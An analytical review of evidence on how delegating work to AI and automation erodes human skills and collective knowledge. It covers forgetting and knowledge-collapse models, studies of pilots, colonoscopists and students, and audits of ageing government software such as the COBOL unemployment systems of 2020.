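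At the learning rate from the school tests, recovery does take centuries, but only from a very low starting point, and the forgetting rate paired with it would not bring a society that low in a decade. That forgetting rate is 0.004 a year, so ten years of total delegation would reduce capability by about 4 percent. A country that began at 0.64, where Park and colleagues place the average school score of 2003, would fall to 0.61 and need about eight years to recover. One decade of delegation leads to centuries of recovery only if one combines the forgetting rate of colonoscopists with the learning rate from the school data, and no single skill in the paper has both rates.

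The school-test rate is also a strange measure of learning. Park and colleagues took mathematics scores from PISA, an international test of 15-year-olds, for 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and used internet adoption as a proxy for delegation. Their fitted *a* describes how national averages drifted as the internet spread. If it described how people learn, pupils starting from zero would need about 400 years to reach 0.64. Real pupils get there in about nine years of school, which implies a rate of about 0.57. The last row of the table uses this rate, rounded down to 0.5.

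### Teachers, records and new cohorts

In the capability equation, people learn by building on their own remaining knowledge. That makes sense for one person, who needs algebra before calculus, but it is odd for a society. An average capability of 0.05 could mean that everyone has a twentieth of the skill, or that one person in twenty is an expert. Experts can teach others, and if each trained one new expert every three years, they would grow from 5 percent of the population to half of it in about ten years. An automated electricity dispatcher needs far fewer experts, and a few dozen might be enough even when the national average is close to zero.

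The model can include records and training programmes through *ε*. Park and colleagues suggest that institutions keep *ε* above 0.10, which would cut the recovery time from 2.75/*a* to 1.84/*a*. This gain is modest compared with the effect of good teachers on *a*.

New cohorts help less if they grow up delegating too. In one set of simulations, Park and colleagues replaced 2 percent of the population at each step. The population drifted towards dependence whether newcomers started with the current average capability or a fixed capability of 0.5, though more slowly with the fixed value. The pessimistic result is also more believable for a skill whose last practitioners have gone and whose records leave out what they knew, because no experts remain to start the doubling.

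### What 20 percent practice would achieve

Park and colleagues report that making people do 20 percent of their tasks without AI "preserves 92% more capability" than their baseline. With *K* at 0.9, simulated capability ended at 0.305 with the rule and 0.159 without it. People had started at about 0.8, so even with the rule they lost more than 60 percent of their capability, though the 92 percent figure is easy to misread as the share they kept. Park and colleagues treat 0.5 as the threshold for a resilient society, and only the strictest practice rule they tested, at 40 percent, crossed it. AI breakdowns had a similar effect because they also made people do the work themselves. When the AI was unavailable a quarter of the time, capability ended at 0.346 instead of 0.127.

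Other skills could respond quite differently to the same rule. If practice makes up a fixed share *p* of the work, and we ignore the small *ε*, capability settles at

H = 1 − b(1 − p)/(ap)

or at zero if that number is negative. Take a learning rate of 0.5 a year and 20 percent practice. At the pilots' forgetting rate, capability settles at 0.81, which most employers would probably accept. At the colonoscopy rate it falls almost to zero, and practice would have to exceed 68 percent of the work to keep any of the skill for good. Nobody has measured the learning rate for either group, so the model cannot yet tell a regulator how much practice to require.

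### How well the data support the shape of the model

Each of the short studies supplied one decline over one period, which Park and colleagues used to set one number, *b*. Any falling curve with an adjustable speed can pass through a single point. A skill that fell by 21 percent in 12 weeks might continue to zero or level off at 25 percent. For the pilots, they also had to treat a 38 percent failure rate as a 38 percent loss of capability, although the two are not equivalent. They acknowledge that these fits leave no remaining data to test the model, and that current evidence bears on the speed of forgetting but not on the threshold or the two stable states.

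The school data seem to give the model stronger support, though less than its close fit suggests. With three parameters, the model accounts for about 95 percent of the variation across 102 test results, and it scores better than separate trend lines for each country on a standard measure that penalises extra parameters. But the model also needs a starting level for each country, and lasting differences between countries probably account for much of the variation. Also, 17 points of the 28-point fall in the average score came between 2018 and 2022, when the pandemic closed schools, although Park and colleagues point out that the decline began earlier.

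A more basic problem is that the fit used internet adoption as a given input, so it did not involve the delegation equation. Without that equation, the model has no second stable state, as Huang and Vishnoi's result for fixed delegation suggests. Even a perfect fit to the school data would therefore not be evidence of a threshold.

### Knowledge as a by-product

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026), an MIT working paper, is about what a profession knows collectively. It distinguishes general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from context-specific knowledge, such as one patient's symptoms, and a good decision needs both.

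People often acquire general knowledge while solving their own specific problems. A software engineer who tracks down a rare bug fixes her own system and also learns something about software that would help others. She does all the work, but most of the benefit of the general lesson goes to other people. Economists call this benefit to others an *externality*, and because of it people put too little effort into learning even without AI. If an AI fixes her bug, she has less reason to investigate it and may never learn the general lesson.

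General knowledge in the model is the precision *X* with which people understand the common facts of their field. From one period to the next it changes as follows:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + cNe) + v

Here *e* is each person's effort, *N* is the number of people who pool what they learn, and *c* is the amount of general knowledge that a unit of effort yields. *v* is how much the world changes between periods, which makes old knowledge less accurate. Suppose *v* is 0.1 and *X* is 5. If everyone stops learning, *X* falls to 3.3 after one period, 2.5 after two and 0.83 after ten. To keep *X* at 5, people must add 5 in every period.

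Each person chooses how much effort to make by weighing its cost against the chance of a good decision:

U = wG(X) + (1 − w)G(X)G(Y) − cost of effort

*G* is the probability that an estimate is close enough to be useful, and *w* is the value of general knowledge without any knowledge of the case. *Y* is the precision of what the person knows about the case. It is the sum of what she knew beforehand, what her effort adds and the accuracy of the AI's advice. Because effort and advice add together, good advice makes effort less worthwhile. Because *G*(*X*) multiplies *G*(*Y*), even the best possible advice about a case is useless to people who have no general knowledge.

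### The collapsed state and the accuracy threshold

That multiplication also makes effort less rewarding as general knowledge declines. Whether the decline feeds on itself depends on how sharply people cut their effort in response. Economists measure this as an *elasticity*, the percentage change in effort for a one percent change in its reward. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that total collapse is a stable state only if the elasticity is above 4.

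The threshold elasticity of 4 comes from comparing the effort needed to maintain knowledge, *X*, with the effort people make when *X* is close to zero. If *X* halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. With an elasticity of 2, people cut their effort only to a half, which is more than maintenance requires, so knowledge recovers. With an elasticity of 6, they cut it to an eighth, and knowledge keeps falling. An elasticity of 4 is high, since it means that a 10 percent fall in the reward for learning makes people reduce their effort by about a third.

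Below 4, better AI lowers the stock of general knowledge smoothly, and there is no trap. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a plain-language summary, gives professions with mandatory training as an example of such "sticky" learning. Above 4, a society with moderately accurate AI can settle either at a high level of knowledge or at zero, depending on how much it knows at the start. The more accurate the AI, the more the society must know at the start to reach the high level. Past a critical accuracy, the high level no longer exists, and knowledge falls to zero from any starting point.

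Welfare can fall well before that. Better advice improves today's decisions, but each improvement is worth less than the one before. The loss of general knowledge makes every decision worse, and it does more harm as that knowledge becomes scarce. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, under a mild condition on what people know beforehand, long-run welfare peaks at some level of accuracy and falls beyond it, even when the elasticity is below 4.

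Under the policy they derive from this, a regulator would first suppress the AI's personal recommendations completely, until people had rebuilt the stock of general knowledge. It would then allow them again but add enough random noise to hold their accuracy at the best level. Suppression works only if enough knowledge remains at the start, because below a certain level people would have too little reason to learn even without AI.

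The policy looks better in the model than it would in practice. Acemoglu and colleagues judge it by average welfare over an infinite future, and a moratorium of any finite length does not lower that average. The regulator would also have to aim for an accuracy close to the level that causes collapse, and nobody knows that level. In their formulas, the best accuracy is more than 80 percent of that level when the elasticity is above 4 and the number of people who pool their knowledge is very large.

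They also find that better pooling of what people learn is a safer measure. Raising *N* increases welfare at every level of AI accuracy at which knowledge survives, and it also raises the critical accuracy. But the gains shrink quickly. Once *N* is large, each tenfold increase raises the critical accuracy by about the same amount.

### Objections to the knowledge model

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model has no overlapping generations. Everyone in it lives for one period and learns only to improve their own decisions. Real professions have senior members who teach, check other people's work and care about the field's reputation, and an AI that advises on individual cases does not remove their motives for doing so. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, because anthropologists have explained long human lifespans by the help grandmothers give in raising and teaching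 children. These senior members would add a positive amount to *cNe* even when novices stop trying, so *X* could never reach zero. Acemoglu and colleagues prove the same result for general knowledge that AI generates without human help.

This is a good objection to total collapse, but a low-knowledge trap is still possible. In the example with *v* at 0.1, specialists would have to add only 0.11 per period to hold *X* at 1, but 45 times as much to hold it at 5. A few specialists could keep a field alive without making it strong enough for novices to find learning worthwhile. Specialists also retire, and if novices do not learn now, there will be no senior specialists in thirty years. In a model with generations, specialists might therefore only delay the decline by the length of a career. Robbins proposes permanent posts in which senior practitioners audit and correct AI output, but those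 posts would need juniors as well.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, point out that nobody has measured the elasticity the collapse depends on. They expect it to vary, since doctors and engineers have licences, liability and reputations that keep them learning. They also argue that AI can produce general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting protein structures, and can help people turn private solutions into public documentation. Acemoglu and colleagues do allow for AI that adds to or pools general knowledge, and find that better advice still erodes that knowledge unless those effects are strong, but how strong they are is an empirical question.

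The most direct evidence for the mechanism comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer each other's questions. Kallel and El Louadi cite a study in which questions fell by about a quarter, relative to comparable sites, in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. That fits the model, but programmers may have moved the same reasoning to private chats and company wikis. Kallel and El Louadi also doubt that any government could cap the accuracy of AI, because no developer wants to sell a worse product than its rivals. They would rather improve how people share knowledge.

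In *Discussion of "AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse" and the geopolitical backdrop*, Fetzer thinks the model is too optimistic about markets, which pay well for predictions about individuals and badly for checking and sharing knowledge. He suggests that skilled trades in Britain have already undergone some collapse because employers had little reason to train workers who could take their skills elsewhere. He gives no figures, but if he is right, a society can lose a skill through the same kind of externality without any AI.

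The model also fits an adviser better than an allocator. A doctor has to understand an AI's advice before she can use it, but a dispatch engine acts on its own results, and the power stations would keep running for some time even if nobody understood those results. People would lose the ability to notice that the grid had changed and the engine's limits no longer matched it. The equation for *X* describes that loss quite well, but the payoff equation does not, because it makes decisions worthless as soon as human knowledge is gone.

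### Telling a threshold from a gradual decline

Both models treat expertise as a stock that runs down unless people keep working, and in both, AI reduces the work they do. In the models, people respond to how well the AI performs now, and no employer trains staff for a failure ten years away.

The models make a loss of expertise hard to reverse for different reasons. In Park and colleagues' equations, the factor (*H* + *ε*) makes people with little skill learn slowly. If people stop delegating, capability rises from any level, so the loss is slow to reverse but never permanent. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, knowledge can stay at zero even after the AI is gone. This requires that knowledge of a case be useless without general knowledge, that no general knowledge arrive from another source, and that the elasticity exceed 4. Enough compulsory practice would end the decline in the first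 model. In the second, a society would have to pay or require people to learn things that did not yet benefit them, or import the knowledge.

To find out whether a real skill has a threshold, researchers could give the same AI to teams with different levels of skill, let each team decide how much to use it, and regularly test everyone without the AI. Huang and Vishnoi propose estimating the threshold from such records. If there is a threshold, teams that start on opposite sides of it should move further apart in skill, even if they start close together. If the decline is gradual, all the teams should approach the same level.

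Researchers could then take the AI away from some teams and return others to an earlier, weaker version. If skill declines gradually, teams given the weaker version should return to the skill they had when they first used it, while teams that have crossed a threshold would stay near the lowest skill level. Researchers could learn something sooner from the speed of recovery after complete removal, because Park and colleagues' equation implies that people who have lost nearly all their skill improve slowly at first and then faster. But that pattern would confirm only the equation's learning term, since many skills could improve slowly at first without having a threshold.

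These tests have to follow individual teams, because a national average would fall smoothly even with a threshold if thousands of teams crossed it at different times.

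## Experiments and clinical studies on people who stop practising

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) described how operators of automated plants could lose the skills they would need in an emergency. Designers who consider people unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the rest to the operator. The operator spends most of the time watching and gets little practice. When the operator has to take over, something has probably gone wrong, so the job demands more skill than usual.

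Researchers can test much of Bainbridge's argument, though she reported no experiment of her own. She wrote that hand skills fade without use, so a once-expert operator who takes over may overcorrect and send the plant swinging around its target. Knowledge also becomes harder to recall the less people use it. Operators who only watch lose track of what the plant is doing and cannot catch up at once. People who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process. The first supervisors of automated plants had learned by running plants themselves, and she passed on a concern that their successors would lack that experience.

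In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues pooled experiments on people taking over from automation. The more of a task the machine did, the better people performed while it worked and the worse they performed when it failed. Their performance after a failure suffered most when the machine had chosen actions as well as analysed information. This supports Bainbridge's view that taking over is hard. But people can fail this way without having lost any skill, because they were not following events when the machine stopped.

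### Airline pilots without their automation

In 1971 Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and tested them again. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) reports that the pilots could still read the instruments and steer well if they had learned thoroughly, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping their place in them and recognising abnormal situations.

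Modern airline pilots keep flying but stop doing parts of the job. Casner and colleagues put 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flying hours, into a simulator and took away one automated system after another. A copilot working with the researchers carried out the pilots' orders but did not point out their mistakes.

The pilots could still fly by hand. During the arrival, they strayed from an assigned altitude on 5 of 48 occasions without the autopilot or the display that tells pilots how to move the controls, compared with 1 of 48 with both. That difference could have been due to chance. Only two of the pilots said they ever practised flying without these aids.

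The pilots did much worse when they had to navigate with radio beacons instead of the flight computer, a skill none of them practised. All but one could still tune the equipment correctly, but only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, three descended below the minimum safe altitude, and six then flew the wrong heading. They remembered how to work the equipment but lost track of where they were and what came next.

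Casner and colleagues also disabled the fault warnings without telling the pilots and made some instruments give false readings. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. Five did not check the other altimeters, which were working, and all five strayed from their altitude. This may be the study's most relevant result for people who have to correct an automated allocator, because noticing an odd reading was much easier than working out which reading to trust.

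The study did not test the same pilots earlier, so it cannot show that their skills had declined. Some may never have been good at diagnosing faults. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. This fits the idea that people keep their skills by following what the automation does, but it also fits the simpler explanation that inattentive people make more errors in any cockpit.

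Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, tested a larger group of 57 Airbus pilots on a 45-minute approach and landing. The pilots had very different amounts of practice and training, and this had a significant effect on their manual flying. So manual skills probably fade somewhat, even if they last longer than thinking skills.

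### Colonoscopy with and without AI

Doctors use colonoscopy to find and remove adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI systems can now mark suspicious spots on the doctor's screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied how well doctors performed without such a system after they had become used to it.

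Four Polish centres introduced AI for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then switched it on or off according to the date. Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the introduction and 22.4 percent of 648 patients after it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

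The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025), suggested that the heavier workload could explain the result. The patients were also slightly younger in the second period, though Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and still found a fall.

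Detection also fell more among the five female doctors, from 37.5 to 22.4 percent, than among the 14 men, whose drop from 25.2 to 22.4 percent could easily be chance. The women account for about two-thirds of the lost detections. Their starting rate was unusually high, and unusually high results tend to fall back on a second measurement.

The results with AI give another reason for doubt. In the second period, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients examined with AI, also below the original 28.4 percent. In a randomised trial, the same device had raised detection by about 20 percent, so if nothing else had changed, the rate with AI should have been about 34 percent. A change in the patients or the workload would lower detection both with and without AI, and this seems at least as likely as the doctors having become so much less careful that AI could not make up for it.

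Even if AI caused the whole fall, the doctors probably didn't forget anything, because they still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI during those three months. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who rely on a machine become less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without it. Such a change in attention might reverse much faster than a loss of knowledge. The study is also a poor basis for the forgetting rate that Park and colleagues took from it, because their calculation assumed that the doctors had delegated everything.

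### After the tool is withdrawn

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial in which 13 doctors worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. They performed 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Seven had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and six had done more. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres, as judged by eye, instead of adenomas confirmed in a laboratory.

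The table shows how often doctors in the two studies found at least one growth of the kind they were counting.

| Doctors | Before AI | Using AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI withdrawn) |
| Norwegian, less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI withdrawn) |

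Neither Norwegian group was significantly better or worse after AI than before it. The less experienced doctors' apparent gain, from 31.9 to 36.3 percent, almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences between doctors and patients. The experienced doctors' odds of finding a polyp were 0.93 times their original level (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12), compared with 0.69 in Poland. A modest loss is therefore still possible in Norway, but one as large as the Polish estimate looks unlikely, although the two studies used different measures of detection, which limits the comparison.

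Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so deskilling might be temporary and disappear once doctors no longer use the tool. The two research teams are not rivals, since Yuichi Mori belongs to both. For the experienced doctors, the final phase came on average about four months after the AI phase. If they lost any skill, they recovered most of it within months, a far shorter time than the centuries in some of the mathematical models.

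But the trial did not measure unassisted performance during the AI phase, so its results cannot show whether the doctors declined and then recovered or never declined at all. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, and they may have mostly ignored it. Some of the doctors found its sound signal disturbing. The less experienced doctors did come to depend on the tool somewhat, but they were still learning, and two years of ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss of skill. Three of the seven performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last phase.

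Okumura and colleagues followed 53 doctors for three years, during which only some colonoscopies used AI. *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) reports that doctors who had been good at finding adenomas continued to improve in their unassisted work, while weaker ones showed no significant change. Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors could improve for other reasons over three years. This objection is fair, but it also applies to their own trial.

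*Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians in only one study, the Polish one. The clinical evidence for a lasting loss is therefore weak. The evidence against it is not strong either, and none of it comes from doctors who had gone years without working unassisted.

### Practice and retraining

Bainbridge recommended that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if manual control was impractical. A crude simulator can teach them how a process behaves, but they need a realistic one to learn fast and accurate reactions. She saw the main weakness of simulators as their inability to reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so operators need practice in solving problems in general. She thought it ironic to train people to follow instructions and then rely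 on their intelligence.

The study of airline pilots gives some support to this warning. Seven of the 16 pilots said that their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but these seven handled the three faults no better than the other nine. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training rehearses a few familiar failures. With so few pilots, the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit. Even so, a regulator who requires "training for failures" should ask whether trainees know in advance which failures they will face.

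None of these studies retrained people who had clearly lost a skill and measured how long it took. However, in the 1880s the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of syllables, forgot them and then relearned them in less time than he had first needed. If something similar holds for running a power grid, a dispatcher who was out of practice would take less time to train than a beginner. This would help an organisation only while it still had such dispatchers to retrain.

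### Losing a skill and never learning it

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* credits Berzin and Topol with distinguishing deskilling from *never-skilling*, in which beginners don't develop a skill because AI does the work that would have taught it to them. They added *mis-skilling*, in which people learn the AI's errors.

This distinction matters for the pilot study because all 16 pilots had received considerable training in flying by hand and navigating with radio beacons. Casner and colleagues warn that their fairly reassuring result for hand-flying may not hold if future pilots receive less of that training. As Bainbridge feared, an airline could appear to have solved the problem of deskilling while it was still relying on the skills of people who had learned before automation.

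In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues had nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school practise mathematics in one of three ways. Some used only their notes and textbooks, some also had a ChatGPT-like assistant, and some had an AI tutor that followed teachers' guidance and gave hints without giving answers. During practice, pupils with the assistant scored 48 percent higher than those without AI, and pupils with the tutor scored 127 percent higher. All of them then took an exam without AI. Pupils who had used the assistant scored 17 percent lower than those who had practised without AI, while those who had used the tutor scored about the same as those who had practised without AI.

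The guarded tutor avoided the harm, but it did not make students better at mathematics, even though their work improved greatly during practice. A manager who ranked the three groups by their assisted work would have put them in the wrong order.

Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a similar experiment at the AI company Anthropic, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 programmers to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them, and randomly gave half of them an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, and the AI group had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a future maintainer would need most. People who used the assistant to ask about concepts did much better than those who had it write the code.

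Both experiments assigned people at random, so they provide stronger evidence of a cause than the Polish study does. But they tested people soon after the practice, on what they had learned in a few sessions at most. A programmer who understood little on the first afternoon might catch up over the next month, especially if her boss expected her to maintain the code, or she might keep relying on the assistant every day and never catch up. A single session cannot show which is more common.

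Other trainees have learned more with AI. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* studied trainees sewing up kidney wounds with a surgical robot. AI showed one group the path an expert would follow, and that group continued to outperform the others in three tests without guidance. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) compared doctors who had learned colonoscopy with and without AI, and reported that those trained with AI worked better independently. The study included only six doctors, so one talented trainee could account for much of the difference.

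What the learners still had to do themselves may help explain why these results differ. The surgical trainees moved the needle themselves, and the colonoscopy trainees still had to steer the instrument and examine the bowel. But the pupils with the ordinary assistant could copy an answer, and some programmers let the AI write everything. AI seems to harm learning most when it removes the step the learner is supposed to learn, and it may help when it shows the learner how to do that step.

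Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues (2026), in *AI as Teammate*, similarly argue that in medical training, rules for a whole class of trainees are too coarse, because each trainee decides task by task what to hand over to AI. They cite an account of a second-year resident who had a flawless AI-written patient note but struggled to explain the reasoning in it. Their scheme for deciding which tasks to delegate is still a proposal, and it depends on trainees judging their own knowledge well. In a study they cite, 95 to 98 percent of first-year medical students overestimated their performance with simulated patients.

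### From individuals to an organisation after twenty years

The longest studies in this section follow people for about three years, and most are far shorter. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and academic staff three times over six months as daily AI use became almost universal among them. On the hardest mathematical problem, fewer than half of the answers were correct, and participants' confidence exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points, which is worrying if users are expected to catch a machine's mistakes. But the survey had no control group and at most 36 participants at a time, and the researchers acknowledge that six months is too short to show long-term changes in skill or whether such changes reverse.

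Testing individuals can make an organisation look weaker than it is. Casner and colleagues told the copilot not to point out mistakes, but in a real cockpit the copilot might have noticed the working altimeter. Engineers repairing an old allocator can also consult colleagues, read the code and call a retired expert. On the other hand, the pilots had trained on the aircraft and it was well documented, and the experimenters knew the answers because they had planted the faults. An organisation that inherits an unfamiliar system may have incomplete documents and nobody who can confirm that a repair has worked.

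Staff also change over time. If 5 percent of the remaining original staff leave each year, about 36 percent of the original group are still there after twenty years. Studies of forgetting apply to those who stayed. For staff who joined later, the more relevant evidence comes from experiments on pupils and programmers learning something for the first time, which lasted a few sessions.

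## What archives and audits show about old systems and lost skills

The best evidence for periods longer than a few years comes from the files of organisations that kept old systems running or tried to revive old skills. These files cover up to sixty years and record what organisations did after their experts had left. But most of them concern payroll programs, warheads and submarines rather than systems that allocate critical resources, and auditors tend to look hardest where something has already gone wrong.

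### Why software needs maintenance

The machine a stored program runs on and the inputs it receives usually change before long, even though the program itself does not decay. A column in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, lists what changes around a program: the hardware, the software it works with, what users want from it, and what attackers know about its weaknesses. A tax program also has to be updated whenever tax rules change.

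The computer scientist Meir Lehman studied the growth of an IBM operating system with his colleague László Bélády, and from 1974 he set out several "laws" of software evolution. According to the law of continuing change, people who use a program in the real world must keep adapting it, or it will become steadily less useful to them. According to the law of increasing complexity, these adaptations make the program more complicated unless somebody works to simplify it. For example, a program written to dispatch power from a few dozen coal stations has to change when thousands of batteries and solar panels join the grid. Lehman did not apply the laws to programs whose task never changes, such as calculating square roots.

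A maintenance budget has to pay for both adapting a system and simplifying its code, but users notice only the adaptations. Claimants will complain if a new benefit rate is missing, but not if the code behind it is a mess, so a manager short of money can put off simplifying it for years. Eventually programmers spend so long working out the side effects of each change that the adaptations are late too.

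Lehman's laws generalise from a small number of large programs. In 2000, Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu found that the core of the Linux operating system was growing at an accelerating rate, although Lehman's work had suggested that growing complexity would slow a program's growth. Linux has many contributors who reorganise its code, so it may have received the work that the second law says is needed to keep complexity down. The law is hard to refute because it makes an exception for programs that receive this work, and anyone can assume that a well-organised old program did.

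Programmers call the extra work that a quick fix causes later *technical debt*, a comparison Ward Cunningham introduced in 1992. Suppose a quick fix saves a team ten days but adds half a day to every later change. After twenty changes, the team has lost all the time it saved, and it keeps losing half a day per change until someone rewrites the code. The debt can still be worth taking on, for example if an agency has to start paying a new benefit by Friday. But unlike a bank loan, technical debt does not appear in the agency's accounts, and the programmer who took it on may have retired before it becomes a serious burden.

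### Federal systems up to sixty years old

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. In its latest audit of legacy systems, *Information Technology* (2025), GAO asked 24 agencies to name the three systems they most needed to modernise. It scored the resulting 69 systems on 16 attributes, such as age, cost and security, and examined the 11 with the worst scores. GAO (2019) reports a similar audit.

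| | 2019 audit | 2025 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Systems that agencies named | 65 | 69 |
| Systems that GAO picked as most in need | 10 | 11 |
| Age in years | 8 to 51 | 23 to 60 |
| Yearly running cost | $337 million | $754 million |
| Complete modernisation plan | 2 | 3 |
| Incomplete plan | 5 | 6 |
| No plan | 3 | 2 |

The two audits mostly examined different systems, so the higher cost in 2025 does not mean that the price of running old software doubled.

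Eight of the 11 systems use old programming languages such as COBOL, which fewer and fewer people know. Seven have security weaknesses that their agencies cannot remove without modernising the systems. But the US Treasury has kept its 51-year-old tax-processing system running by moving the program from one machine to the next, and its hardware was six months old at the time of the audit. The youngest system, at 23 years old, may be in worse condition. It supports the operation of dams and power plants, its oldest hardware is also 23 years old, and its suppliers no longer support any of its hardware or software.

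By GAO's standard, a complete plan contains milestones, describes the work and explains what will happen to the old system. Agencies were already modernising seven of the eight systems that lacked a complete plan. But a plan may not help much. All eight agencies that GAO criticised in 2019 had written the plans it asked for by April 2024, yet by February 2025 agencies had finished only three of the ten modernisations. The Department of Health and Human Services expected to finish its own in 2035. Agencies did better with the wider group of 65 systems, completing 28.

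Other audits that GAO cites show how long modernisation takes. The Federal Aviation Administration takes more than 12 years on average to complete an air traffic control modernisation project after planning it. The Department of Veterans Affairs abandoned three attempts to modernise its health records after 2001. It began a fourth in 2017 and paused it in 2023 after clinicians and patients at the first five sites complained. An agency therefore has to start while some of the people who know the old system are at least 12 years from retirement.

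We can infer little from this evidence about how common the problem is, because GAO chose the worst of the systems that agencies had named. Nobody knows how many legacy systems the government has. Agencies plan to spend 79 percent of their technology budgets on operations and maintenance, but that includes new systems as well as old ones. In 2016 GAO recommended that the White House budget office direct agencies to identify the systems they need to modernise, and the office has still not done so. GAO then suggested that Congress require modernisation plans, but had recorded no legislation as of February 2026.

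The audits are also evidence against the prediction that old systems will collapse once their builders leave. The oldest Treasury system on the list has helped process taxes for 59 years, longer than most careers. The audits raise more doubt about whether agencies can change such systems. For example, staff at the tax agency cannot use its main file on individuals to see a taxpayer's account in real time.

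### The unemployment claims of 2020

Americans who lose their jobs claim unemployment insurance from their state. The state's software handles routine claims and passes difficult ones to staff. Every state once ran this software in COBOL, a business programming language from 1959. Navarrete (2026), in *COBOLing Together UI Benefits*, found that 28 states still did in 2020. Before the pandemic, these states delayed a smaller share of payments by more than 70 days than the 22 states with newer systems did.

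IEEE Spectrum reported in April 2020 that more than 16 million people had filed unemployment claims in three weeks. Congress also added 600 dollars a week to every payment, let people claim for longer, and included self-employed and gig workers, whom the ordinary programme excluded. States therefore had to process far more claims than ever while rewriting the software that processed them.

New Jersey's governor, Phil Murphy, suggested adding COBOL skills to the state's online call for health workers. StateTech Magazine (2020) quotes him as wondering "how the heck did we get here". Retired programmers went back to work in several states, though Navarrete reports that there were too few. RAND suggests that payments could have failed widely without these programmers, and it proposes a reserve of critical workers partly because of this episode.

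Retired programmers who knew COBOL still had to learn each state's own program. Wisconsin's unemployment program had about 8.6 million lines of code, which programmers had extended many times over 50 years. It rejected more than 250,000 claims in 2020, compared with 50,000 to 100,000 in earlier years, and a person had to review each one. The state expanded the review unit from 16 people to 140, but in June it was still processing claims from March.

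The old software even affected what Congress decided. Navarrete cites an adviser to the Speaker of the House who said that many policymakers wanted to raise the share of lost wages that benefits replaced. Congress had the authority and the money to do this, but state systems would have taken too long to make the change, so Congress added the same 600 dollars to every payment. As a result, the median recipient received more from unemployment insurance than from their previous job.

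### What the old systems cost

Navarrete, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, estimated the economic damage by comparing credit and debit card spending in the two groups of states. He measured spending relative to its January 2020 level, before and after the president declared an emergency on 13 March. Spending in the two groups had followed similar paths in the weeks before the declaration, but afterwards it fell by 4.1 percentage points more in the COBOL states.

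Some of that gap arose because residents of the COBOL states, which leaned Democratic, were more cautious about the virus and stayed at home more. When Navarrete adjusted for this using each state's 2016 Republican vote share, the gap shrank to 2.8 points. It stayed between 2.4 and 2.8 points when he added infection rates, poverty, education and several other factors. But vote share is only a rough measure of caution. Adjusting for it removed almost a third of the gap, and a better measure might remove more.

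Navarrete also looked for the delays that were supposed to have caused the fall in spending. After the emergency began, the share of first payments that came more than 70 days late rose by 2.1 percentage points more in COBOL states than in other states. The difference is small, since about 19 percent of payments in an average state were that late between June and December. Navarrete thinks the figure understates the real difference because it leaves out the time people spent trying to file a claim. It also leaves out people who gave up.

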